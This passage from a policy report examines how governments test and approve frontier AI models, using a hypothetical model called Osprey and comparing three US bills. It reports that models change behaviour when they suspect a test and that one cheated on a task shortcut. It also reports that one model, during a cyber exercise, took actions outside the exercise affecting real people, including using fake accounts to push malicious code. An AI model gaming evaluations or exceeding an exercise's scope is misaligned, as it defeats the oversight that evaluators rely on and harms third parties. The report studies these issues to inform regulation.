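| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001%, or one in a million | 10 |

To show that the failure rate is below one in a million, Larkfield would need about three million tests without a single failure. If one test failed, it would need about 4.7 million in total. Computers can generate and send that many requests, but someone also has to decide reliably whether each answer was harmful. If a grader overlooked even one harmful answer in a thousand, and those were the answers that mattered, the result would be meaningless.

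The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. Larkfield might have written 30 basic attacks and produced 100 versions of each by changing a few words. If Osprey responds the same way to every version of an attack, Larkfield has effectively run only 30 tests, and the highest plausible failure rate is almost 10%.

It also assumes that the test requests resemble the ones Osprey will receive after launch. Attackers break this assumption. If one in a million possible requests gets past the filters, someone trying requests at random would need about 693,000 attempts for an even chance of finding one. A real attacker changes the wording after each refusal, keeps whatever seems to help, and may have another AI model do the work. Once a request succeeds, the attacker reuses it until Larkfield notices.

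For deliberate misuse, a reviewer will therefore learn more from how much effort it took to break the safeguards than from the percentage of requests the safeguards blocked. Effort is also an uncertain measure, because outsiders may be cleverer or luckier than the testers. Government and private testers spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 before its release, but Amazon reported a jailbreak to officials two days after the release. The percentage is still useful for accidental failures, such as bad medical advice, because ordinary users aren't searching for the model's weak points.

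### When the model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness can undermine even a large, well-designed study. A model that recognizes it is probably being tested may behave differently than it would in normal use, just as drivers slow down when they see a police car.

Recent models very often consider that they might be in a test. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in one test, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends, so awareness of the test matters more than it would in a test of skill. The model may have considered the possibility and then done what it would have done anyway, so the 96% figure doesn't measure how often its behavior changed.

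Anthropic tried to measure whether Mythos 5.2's suspicion that it was being tested affected what it did. Investigators examined signals inside the model as well as its written answers, and an AI judge scored each conversation. The judge found that awareness of a test had shaped a choice in 43% of conversations, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the AI safety forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. If it mostly made Mythos 5.2 more cautious, the tests understate the model's risks, but they may overstate them if the model took risks because nothing seemed real.

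A small experiment suggests how large the effect can be. In another LessWrong post, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% after peralice added one sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. A reviewer who saw only the 7% would have underestimated the problem by a factor of almost five. The added sentence barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. Peralice did this work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative, and a model that is told it is being tested isn't in the same position as one that guesses.

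A model that suspects it is being tested may still behave badly. In a UK AISI exercise last summer, Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had given the model internet access, as a real attacker would have, and its cyber safeguards were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one case, it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

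In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

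Given this advice, it is sensible for reviewers to give less weight to good behaviour from a model that suspects a test, because the model may behave worse when it believes the situation is real. They shouldn't discount bad behaviour in the same way, because the model could mistake a real situation for a test, as Mythos 5 did. This approach makes it harder for a developer to prove that a model has improved. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in follow-up tests, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether training or awareness of the test explains the improvement.

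Testers can try to make their exercises more realistic, but the summer incident showed that this can be dangerous. UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and introduced tighter internet controls and live monitoring, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It resumed most of its work around the start of October. The controls protect the public, but a model without normal internet access lacks a tool that real attackers have, and the restrictions may also make the test easier to distinguish from real use.

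### Changes after testing

Even a perfect test covers only one version of a model on one date. In May 2026, a month after its first evaluation of Mythos Preview, UK AISI tested a newer version with the same name. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that the newer version completed a simulation called The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3. With so few attempts, chance could easily explain that difference. But the newer version also completed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. A regulator who relied on the April results to approve the product would have missed this ability.

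Not every change makes every test out of date. A reviewer could use the distinction between abilities and safeguards to decide what to repeat:

| Change | Results about what the model can do | Results about its safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| The developer loosens or replaces a filter | Still valid | Out of date |
| The developer connects the model to new tools | Out of date | Probably out of date |
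| The developer retrains the model | Out of date | Out of date |
| Someone discovers a better way to prompt the model | Possibly too low | Possibly too optimistic |

Anthropic's decision in August to cut the biology blocks on Fable 5 by about 85% belongs in the first row. The model's knowledge of biology had not increased, but tests of the old filters no longer described the product. Hong and colleagues note that their results may not hold if someone adds software that automates laboratory work, even if the model stays the same. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples, can change both the model's skills and its tendency to refuse requests.

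In the last row, the developer has changed nothing, but users have learned more about the model than the testers knew, as tends to happen with any popular product. No test before launch can prevent this, so somebody has to keep testing the model while it is on sale.

Developers can also release updates without submitting them for government testing. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first submitting it to UK AISI, the first time the company had bypassed the institute, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). Anthropic ran its own tests and had METR, an independent evaluation group, examine how far the model could automate AI research. But the small change in the version number was a poor guide to whether the model needed new cyber tests, since Anthropic itself said the model's hacking skills matched or exceeded those of Mythos 5.

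Tests also go out of date. In November 2025, UK AISI estimated that models' cyber abilities were doubling every eight months. It cut that estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded that pace, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*. If abilities double every 4.7 months, the best models improve about 2.4-fold in half a year. A test that only one model could pass in April may no longer distinguish between the leading models by the end of the year, so the institute keeps building harder ones.

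### What can an imperfect test rule out?

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) is the broadest review of the evidence, with contributions from more than 100 experts. Countries at the 2023 Bletchley summit commissioned the series, and 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU nominated members of its advisory panel, but the experts controlled the content. The report found an "evaluation gap", meaning that tests before deployment don't always predict how a model behaves in the real world, according to CADE's summary, *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*. Some models could already tell a test from real use and change their behaviour, according to AAP's press release on the findings, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. The report came out in February, two months before Anthropic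 announced Mythos Preview, and its warning looks, if anything, too mild given the later figures on evaluation awareness.

Defenders of testing can accept all of this and still argue that tests should be able to stop a launch, because most of the problems above make a dangerous model look safer than it is. Weak elicitation, too few attempts and deliberate underperformance all lower a model's score, so a model that takes over a network despite them has at least that capability. OpenAI relied on this kind of evidence when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra after poor results on two evaluations, and it didn't need a precise estimate of the risk to do so.

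Tests can also support an approval when a model is far from having dangerous abilities. Suppose skilled testers turn off Osprey's filters and give it good tools and extra training. If it still can't solve beginners' hacking puzzles, it is very unlikely to take over a company's network by itself. Reviewers could clear such a model quickly and spend their time on others. This argument is becoming less useful for frontier models, because the strongest ones now complete the hardest simulation UK AISI has built.

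The main risk of relying on worrying test results is a false alarm. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* relays the sceptics' point that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, yet its launch brought no catastrophe. A government that had blocked GPT-5.5 because of those scores would have withheld a useful product, possibly without preventing any harm. But a few months without a catastrophe are weak evidence that the scores were wrong. Safeguards may have stopped some attackers, and others may not have tried yet.

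A high capability score is a good reason to refuse unrestricted access or the release of open weights, because nothing would then stop an attacker from misusing the model. It is a weaker reason to refuse a version that runs on the company's own servers with filters and monitoring. That decision depends mostly on how hard the safeguards are to break and whether the company can find and fix a gap before many people exploit it.

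## Do regulators have the expertise, access and time to judge the evidence?

Judging whether a company's safeguards will hold takes technical skill, and the US civilian office responsible for it is very small. CAISI, which the government now calls CAISSI, gets $10 million a year. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts that at about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget, although American companies build most of the leading models.

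### Money, staff and pay

*NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives CAISI's base budget as $11.0 million and the administration's request for fiscal year 2027 as $28.0 million. IFP, a Washington think tank, counts about $15 million for 2026 because it includes half of a $10 million federal loan spread over two years. IFP estimates that CAISI needs $26 million a year for a minimal service and $84 million to carry out all its tasks under President Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan. The 2027 request would therefore pay for roughly the minimal service, and officials prepared it before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

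Even $84 million may be too low. IFP assumes that tests can run for many years before they need major updates, but frontier models have overtaken UK AISI's hardest cyber simulations within months.

IFP budgets about $350,000 a year for each technical employee, including overhead. At that rate, $10 million would pay for 28 people and leave almost nothing for computing. NIST's *Careers at CAISI* describes six small teams, none of which was hiring at the end of September. The centre has no permanent director. According to ABC News, the government hired one in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months.

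The agencies around CAISI have also shrunk. Its parent, NIST, had lost about 420 employees by May 2025. When the administration proposed cutting another $707 million from the budget of CISA, which helped set up the review process under the June order, the agency had nearly 1,000 fewer staff than in January 2025, according to MeriTalk. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Congress in January that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop (2026).

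UK AISI has reported funding of £66 million a year and a technical staff of more than 100. The European Commission planned for a staff of more than 140 when it created the AI Office in 2024, but that number includes lawyers and economists, and only part of the office works on frontier model safety.

Pay is a problem for all of these agencies. The ordinary US federal pay scale in Washington was capped at $195,200 in 2025, although special hiring rules allow more for senior scientists. UK AISI has advertised research jobs at up to £145,000. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's stock awards alone averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025. CAISI's whole budget would cover fewer than seven awards of that size.

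| Organisation | Money per year | People |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | $10–11 million | Six small teams |
| UK AISI | About $80 million | More than 100 technical staff |
| EU AI Office | Part of the Commission's budget | More than 140 planned in 2024 |
| FDA drug review | $1,458 million from company fees alone | 5,153 full-time equivalents |
| OpenAI | About $6 billion in stock awards alone | About 4,000 in 2025 |

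The comparison with the FDA is somewhat unfair to CAISI. Drug reviewers handle well over a thousand manufacturing changes a year as well as new medicines. Only a few companies build frontier models, so an AI regulator could manage with far fewer than 5,000 people.

It would still struggle with 28. Rozen, Acharya and Shakil name five developers that have submitted models for federal testing or agreed to: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft. Suppose each submits a new model every nine weeks, which is how long Anthropic took to follow Mythos Preview, and each review lasts 30 days. The average number of reviews under way at once would be:

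5 × 30 ÷ 63 ≈ 2.4

Each review would have about 12 people to cover hacking, biology, loss of control and safeguards. Nobody would be free to build new tests or examine Chinese models, which is also part of CAISI's job.

### Which skills do governments already have?

Governments know more than AI companies about some of the dangers. The NSA employs people who break into well-defended networks, so it can judge whether a model's exploit would matter in practice. The US nuclear laboratories hold weapons secrets that private companies cannot lawfully possess, and it is hard to tell a harmless answer about nuclear physics from a dangerous one without knowing those secrets. In 2025 Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration built a classifier to distinguish harmless nuclear conversations from dangerous ones, and it was about 96% accurate in early tests. IFP expects the energy and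 homeland security departments to help CAISI build tests for chemical, biological and nuclear risks in the same way.

Governments lack people who know how frontier models behave. If Osprey fails to break into a simulated network, an NSA specialist can explain which step it got wrong, but it takes someone with a different background to see that Osprey ran out of working memory and would have succeeded with better tools. Specialists who can examine a model's internal signals for signs of deception are even scarcer, and many of them work for the developers. CAISI hires only US citizens, which excludes many of the rest.

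Bringing the two groups together can be slow. CISA still had no access to Mythos Preview weeks after its release, according to IFP. An official who recognises a dangerous answer also may not be allowed to tell the company what is wrong with it, because that knowledge is classified.

### What each level of access reveals

Even an expert can learn only as much as the developer's access allows. Charnock and colleagues describe three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, reviewers send requests and read the answers, sometimes from a version without safeguards. Grey-box access also gives them limited technical data and lets them retrain the model on their own examples. White-box access lets them examine the model's internal workings. Reviewers also need documents and time, which the study treats separately.

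| What reviewers get | What they can learn | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary queries to the public product | Whether a user can get harmful help today | What the model could do without its filters |
| A version without safeguards | What someone could do after a jailbreak or theft | Abilities that the reviewers' prompts fail to bring out |
| The model's written reasoning | Whether it refused a task, failed at it or suspected a test | Reasoning that it doesn't write down |
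| The probability of each possible next word | How likely a rare answer is | Why the model favours that answer |
| Fine-tuning | Abilities and harmful behaviour that a little more training uncovers | Abilities that need better data or more training than reviewers have |
| Internal documents and test records | What the training data covered and which weaknesses the company knows about | Anything the company didn't test or write down |
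| Internal signals and weights | Possible deception or hidden ability that never appears in an answer | What many of the signals mean, and how the filters and account checks around the model perform |

Word probabilities are more useful than they sound. Suppose Osprey gives a particular dangerous three-word answer once in 10,000 attempts. Reviewers who asked the question 1,000 times would have about a 90% chance of never seeing it. If they could read the probabilities, they might find that Osprey chooses the first word 5% of the time, the second 4% of the time after the first, and the third 5% of the time after both:

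0.05 × 0.04 × 0.05 = 0.0001, or one in 10,000

The reviewers could estimate the risk of that exact answer with one query, but they would have to think of the wording themselves, and Osprey might produce the same advice in other words.

One type of access can't fully replace another. For example, Charnock and colleagues point out that even reviewers who have all the training data would find it very hard to detect a backdoor (a hidden instruction that changes a model's behaviour when a secret phrase appears) through ordinary queries. Deeper access also takes longer to use, so reviewers can learn little from three days of full access.

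Developers worry that outsiders will leak trade secrets or learn how to defeat the filters. Under the study's proposal, reviewers would work through a controlled connection or at the developer's offices, so that the weights never leave the company's computers. This protects reasonably well against theft of the weights, but reviewers could still remember or misuse a weakness they had found.

In practice, outsiders have had much less than full access. OpenAI and Anthropic had given CAISI and UK AISI details of their filters' design, known weaknesses and scores. But a January 2026 study by Charnock and colleagues found no outside evaluator that had tried white-box testing on a closed model. The study used public information, so some government testers may have had more access than it shows. METR once had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that METR's findings didn't contradict the company's internal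 results. The European Commission now has the strongest position on paper because it can demand source code and weights, but its engineers would still need the hardware and skill to use them.

### What fits into 30 days?

Under the EU's Code of Practice, 20 business days is long enough for most model evaluations. The June order allows reviews of up to 30 days, which include 20 to 22 weekdays, so its longest review is about as long as the usual European minimum.

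Testers have often had little time to examine a model before its release. UK AISI and Apollo Research, a private evaluation group, had under a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before it was released in 2025. Charnock and colleagues say that in three weeks or less, evaluators can often find only obvious weaknesses, because they usually have no time to design new tests or repeat the ones that went wrong. By that measure, CAISI was unlikely to complete a thorough review in the 13 days of GPT-5.6's limited preview.

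Suppose CAISI receives Osprey for the full 30 days, with a version that has no safeguards and permission to fine-tune it. A realistic plan might look like this:

| Days | Work |
|---|---|
| 1–5 | Set up secure access and run existing tests on hacking and biology |
| 6–14 | Put Osprey, without safeguards, into simulated networks and read the records |
| 15–21 | Attack the safeguards and test a fine-tuned copy |
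| 22–26 | Repeat tests that failed or gave suspicious results |
| 27–30 | Write the conclusions and hear Larkfield's response |

Reading the records could easily take longer than running the tests. IFP notes that evaluators must go through hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to see whether it really solved a problem or failed because the question was flawed. If Osprey makes 300 attempts and each leaves 50 pages, the reviewers have 15,000 pages to read. At 40 pages an hour, one person would need 375 hours, or more than nine weeks of work. Ten people could finish in a week if they did nothing else. Another AI model could pick out the suspicious passages, but the reviewers would need to know how often it misses one.

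The plan leaves no time to build a new simulation if Osprey is too capable for the existing ones to test. It also works only if Larkfield doesn't retrain the model halfway through. Officials can avoid that risk by asking for a nearly finished model, but they would then find any serious problem close to the launch date, when the company least wants to hear about it.

Deadlines can also affect the decision. In 2008 Carpenter and two colleagues found that medicines approved in the last two months before an FDA deadline were more likely to have later safety problems than those approved at other times. The FDA disputed the data, and the medicines that take longest may be the hardest cases. The finding is still a reason to let officials extend a review when the evidence is incomplete, which the June order doesn't provide for.

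### The request to test in America first

Governments can save time by sharing the work, as CAISI and UK AISI did with Kimi K3 in July 2026. Two months later the White House put that cooperation in doubt.

*White House tells AI giants to hold models back* (Koopman, 2026) reported on 25 September that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior official explained that "they're American companies" and said the policy applied to every new frontier model. *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reported that the administration wanted to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners.

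The administration's request to test models before UK AISI makes some sense. A model that can find flaws in American networks is more likely to leak if more people have it, and officials may want to repair those networks first. But UK AISI had already tested several such models without any reported leak, and the administration was asking it to wait for a centre with an eighth of its budget. Although the administration asked only to go first, Britain would have no time to test before release if Washington used its full 30 days and the company launched on day 31.

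Britain lost early access to Mythos 5.1. Anthropic said it was initially limiting the model to US organisations while it worked with the government to add international partners. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. However, OpenAI had let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before release. Koopman also reported that several of the institute's staff had been off work with stress as AI advanced.

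The administration had dropped the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report that The Straits Times carried without confirmation from the White House or the two companies. The dispute was short, and nobody has shown that it let a dangerous model through. The main harm may be to planning, since UK AISI can't assign a team to a model that may never arrive.

### Dependence on the companies

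Regulatory capture means that an agency comes to serve the industry it is supposed to oversee. This can happen without bribery, because officials may come to rely on companies so much for information, jobs and goodwill that they find it hard to imagine refusing them.

AI testing has several of the usual conditions for regulatory capture. Developers submit models to CAISI voluntarily, so a company that dislikes a finding can offer less next time. The developer knows which version it supplied, which tests it left out and what it saw during training, while officials know only what it tells them. IFP finds that competition keeps much of the knowledge about frontier capabilities secret, and that briefings to policymakers tend to be general and sanitised. Outsiders can't easily check the terms of the agreements either. Rozen and colleagues reported that details of those with Google, xAI and Microsoft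 disappeared from the Commerce Department's website after the department announced them.

Staff move between AI companies and government, partly because few other people have the right experience. Geoffrey Irving, for example, worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before he joined UK AISI. This helps the institute, because a former developer knows where problems are easy to miss. The movement is more worrying when officials hope to return to industry, since they may avoid angering a future employer. Governments could require a waiting period before officials take jobs with companies whose models they reviewed, but that would make government jobs even less attractive.

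IFP wants Congress to create a foundation through which industry and philanthropists could support parts of NIST, including CAISI. Donations would give AI developers influence over the body that examines their models, especially if they could stop donating after a bad result. The FDA also takes money from the companies it regulates, but the law sets the fees, and a company can't get a refund just because officials rejected its drug. Compulsory fees would be a safer way to fund AI reviews.

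CAISI's official duties also conflict. It tests American models, but NIST tells it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 because it decided that one agency shouldn't both promote and police nuclear power. The same objection applies to CAISI, although the conflict is milder for now because CAISI has no power to regulate anyone.

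Political pressure is a separate risk. Two unnamed former officials told ABC News that the government recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials there could alter or soften findings to please the technology industry. Others think the connection could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could be right, because a centre with more money but less independence might run more tests and still publish fewer awkward results.

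Publication would help outsiders notice this. In June 2026 Senator Budd, a Republican, wrote to the White House about reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He wanted the research to stay public as far as possible and CAISI to work alongside the NSA. After those reports, CAISI released assessments of two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, but by August members of Congress were asking why its public reporting had stopped. If it publishes only on foreign models, Americans will know more about the weaknesses of Chinese models than about those of the models most of them use.

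### Can the developer carry the burden of proof?

Some supporters of approval would reply that regulators don't need to match the developers if the company bears the burden of proof, as drug companies do. An AI regulator could make Larkfield build the tests, pay for them and explain the results.

The reply is partly right, because finding a flaw in an argument is usually easier than making an argument without flaws. Dille (2026), in *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds*, reports that federal investigators developed detailed attack plans with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok despite the safeguards on all four. They work for the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress and doesn't build AI models. Their result doesn't show how much the chatbots added to what a terrorist could find elsewhere, but it would be enough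 for a regulator to require a company to explain why its safeguards had failed.

A small team can also check a large body of evidence by sampling it. Suppose Larkfield submits 1,000 test results and has wrongly marked 5% of them as safe. If officials choose 60 at random and grade them again, their chance of finding at least one error is:

1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 95%

The method works only on the evidence that Larkfield submits. If Larkfield ran 20 sets of tests and sent in only the 15 with good results, officials could check every page and find nothing wrong. To detect the omission, they would need a rule requiring developers to register each test before running it, and access to Larkfield's computer records to see whether the company had complied. Sampling also wouldn't reveal a danger that Larkfield never thought to test for. The regulator needs people who know the subject well enough to identify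 such a danger and ask for evidence that isn't in the file.

Boeing's 737 MAX shows the risk of relying on the applicant's work. Key FAA officials didn't know about a change to the flight-control program, so they couldn't question it. An AI regulator in that position would either trust the developer or refuse to approve whatever it didn't understand. Refusal is safer when the danger is severe, but if the agency refused every new model, companies and their customers would soon press politicians to overrule it.

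Putting the burden on developers would therefore spare a regulator much of the work of building and running tests. The regulator would still need its own specialists in hacking, biology and model behaviour, with enough access to repeat the most important results. CAISI's six teams already cover most of those subjects, but the present arrangement is voluntary, so a developer that gives them poor evidence can launch anyway.

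## Which approval systems have been proposed, and which problems would they solve?

Three proposals in Congress would replace voluntary testing with legal duties. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a draft by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the commerce secretary block a release. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would leave most of the checking to government-licensed private organisations.

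In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed barring advanced AI systems from interstate commerce until they met certain safety criteria. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reports that the Energy Department would have run the tests, which could have covered a system's training data and weights as well as its behaviour. The bill did not become law. The new proposals all give the testing to the Commerce Department, which already has CAISI.

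### The three main bills

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare three proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would set up a new regulator and give the government some power to block dangerous models, but they differ on who tests a model and what happens if nobody makes a decision.

| Part | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Release of an advanced model | Internal or external deployment | Over 10^26 training operations; the heaviest duties fall on the largest developers |
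| Standard | The regulator's evaluation regime | Binding government standards | No binding federal standard |
| Evidence | Assessments by independent verification organisations | Tests by government staff inside the company | Assessments by independent verification organisations |
| Decision-maker | The regulator, which must approve | The commerce secretary, who can block | The developer, except in an emergency |

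The Administrative Procedure Act would partly meet the need for a deadline and an appeal, because it requires agencies to decide licence applications within a reasonable time and lets companies challenge a refusal in court. These rules would apply to AI model approvals unless Congress wrote an exception, as it did for export controls.

**MONITOR** is the only one of the three proposals that creates a full licensing system. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. It would formalise the veto, but the administration has not published a procedure, so the regulator would have to write one.

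**SAFE** goes furthest. Its evaluators would test a model before the company's own staff could use it. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people, such as the break-ins of summer 2026. CAISI could require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could use these powers to ban fully automated AI research. Limits on capability growth would be hard to enforce, though, because officials would need a reliable measure of capability, and the leading models keep exceeding the range of the tests.

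The emergency power in SAFE would apply almost at once, but most of the other measures would take effect after 18 months, enough time for a developer that released a model every nine weeks to launch eight. Until the standards arrived, the commerce secretary could halt a model without a detailed rule about what makes one safe, as in June 2026, but would have to point to an emergency. Rep. Sara Jacobs describes the power as one for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

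**FRONTIER** began as a bipartisan bill in July, and Trahan published a summary of a revised version on 19 November. The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), shows how a system of private verification could work in detail. It sorts developers by their revenue and AI spending over the previous three years:

| Developer | Size | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any size, if it trains a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a safety report by launch; report critical incidents within 72 hours |
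| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Publish and follow a risk plan; hire a yearly auditor; report on internal use, usually every three months |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Hire an independent verification organisation |

A company must meet both size thresholds to move up a row. A laboratory that had raised and spent $12 billion but sold almost nothing would therefore be exempt from the risk plan, the audit and the verifier. It might be using a very capable model internally, with no customers to notice a problem.

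The July text also lets the regulator raise the computing threshold but not lower it. If more efficient training let developers build dangerous models with computing below the threshold, the regulator would need Congress to extend the law to them.

The proposal does define acceptable risk. A developer's precautions are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, given the likelihood and size of each. This resembles the FDA's test for medicines, but verifiers would have no trial results to weigh, so two honest verifiers could easily disagree.

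### How independent verification would work

An independent verification organisation is a private body that the government licenses to check developers' safety claims. The idea appeared earlier in a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. According to LawAI, these bodies would regularly evaluate whether companies were doing enough to reduce risk. The draft's sponsors turned its part on frontier models into the July FRONTIER Act in seven weeks, which *Congress moves at tech pace* calls fast for Congress on any subject.

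Under the July text, an organisation that wants a licence submits a plan to the under secretary of commerce for AI security, a new post. The plan describes the tests the organisation would use, the qualifications of its staff and how it would keep its methods up to date. Officials grant the licence only if they find that the organisation is independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan is adequate.

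A very large developer then hires one of these organisations and gives it access to unredacted records, staff and systems. The verifier examines the company's precautions as a whole, including those for internal use. It reports at least every six months and must send each report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company can't persuade it to soften the findings before officials see them.

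Supporters expect private verification to cope better with rapid change than a fixed set of rules. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman, head of Fathom, a group that supports the bill, argues for a competitive market of verifiers "who are accountable for real-world outcomes". Private verifiers could also pay salaries closer to industry levels than CAISI can.

Competition may not have the effect Freedman wants, because the verifiers would be competing for the developers' business. A company that can choose its examiner has a reason to choose a lenient one, and aviation has shown the danger of leaving checks to people who depend on the manufacturer. The July text includes conflict-of-interest rules to prevent this. It also requires the under secretary to revoke a verifier's licence if a model it verified turns out to lack acceptable precautions, unless the verifier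 had reported the problem and the developer had failed to fix it.

That rule could make verifiers too cautious, since one that lists every conceivable weakness is safer from losing its licence. It could also have little effect for years, because catastrophes are rare. If a lenient verifier let the yearly chance of a disaster at its client rise to 2%, it would still have a good chance of seeing no disaster in ten years:

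0.98^10 ≈ 82%

Officials would therefore have to check the verifiers' work themselves instead of waiting for something to go wrong. The government could reduce the conflict of interest further by assigning a verifier to each developer and paying it from a compulsory industry fee. Someone in government would still need enough expertise to tell a good testing plan from a bad one.

### Osprey under the three bills

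Suppose one of these bills has been fully in force for a year. Larkfield, which counts as very large under the bill, wants to launch Osprey on 1 June. A competitor of the same size plans to launch a similar model a week later.

In Larkfield's own tests, Osprey took over a simulated company network in 1 of 20 attempts. A second team, with better tools, succeeded in 7 of 20. If both teams had been equally good at bringing out Osprey's skill, a gap at least that wide would occur by chance only about 4% of the time, so the tools probably explain much of the difference. Larkfield objects that nobody was defending the simulated network, and that a real company would have noticed the attack.

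Under MONITOR, the second team works for a verification organisation, and Osprey cannot launch until the Commerce regulator approves it. If the regulator refuses, Larkfield can go to court. A judge would ask whether officials considered the evidence and explained their decision, but would probably not rule on whether 7 successes in 20 is too many. Larkfield could also sue over an unreasonable delay, but the competitor could probably launch before a court heard the case.

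The competitor needs approval too, so it can't win by ignoring the process. It could still gain an advantage if its verifier used weaker tools and reported only two successes. The regulator would have to make verifiers use comparable methods, or Osprey might fail because its examiners were better.

Under SAFE, the second team would be government evaluators, who would have tested Osprey before Larkfield's engineers started using it. The two sides would probably have discovered their disagreement months before June. Larkfield couldn't switch examiners, and the same government standard would apply to its competitor. A good standard would specify how many attempts the testers make, what tools they use and whether the network has defenders. Larkfield could then argue that the evaluators departed from the standard, which is much easier to prove than that Osprey is safe.

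If the commerce secretary allows the launch, Larkfield would still be liable if Osprey broke into a network when nobody had asked it to. But Larkfield might not be liable if a criminal told Osprey to attack a hospital and it did, because SAFE's rule concerns unintended actions by the model.

Under FRONTIER, the second team again works for a verification organisation, but Larkfield decides whether to launch. It can launch on 1 June even if the verifier has criticised its precautions, as long as it publishes its safety report by then. It must not knowingly give a false impression in that report, so leaving out the 7 successes would be risky.

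According to PolicyRisk's summary of the July bill, the commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use only if there was an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could lapse after about 45 days, while a final order would generally last up to 90 days and could be renewed.

The July text defines a catastrophic risk much as California's SB 53 does. To be imminent, the risk must also be "present or impending". Larkfield would argue that success in a simulation doesn't make a disaster imminent.

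Larkfield might also argue, as Anthropic did over Fable 5, that other AI models already give hackers the same help. The July text weakens this defence because it excludes information available in a similar form elsewhere only if the other source is not a foundation model, meaning a general AI model adaptable to many tasks. A competitor's chatbot would therefore not count, which would stop companies from each excusing a release by pointing to the one before. Larkfield could still rely on another part of the definition, which covers help with weapons only if that help "is not publicly available".

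| Bill | Who decides | By when | What Larkfield can contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR | The Commerce regulator | Within a reasonable time, unless the law sets a deadline | The refusal, its reasons or the delay |
| SAFE | The commerce secretary, using the government's own tests | Before internal use and again before release | Whether the tests followed the standard and Osprey failed them |
| FRONTIER | Larkfield | Larkfield chooses the date | An emergency order, mainly on whether the danger is imminent |

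SAFE handles this dispute best because it brings out the disagreement early and holds both sides to the same standard. It also relies most on government staff. MONITOR could produce a similar result if the regulator published clear test methods. FRONTIER would give officials and the public much more information than they have now, but it would probably not stop the launch.

### Emergency powers and narrower proposals

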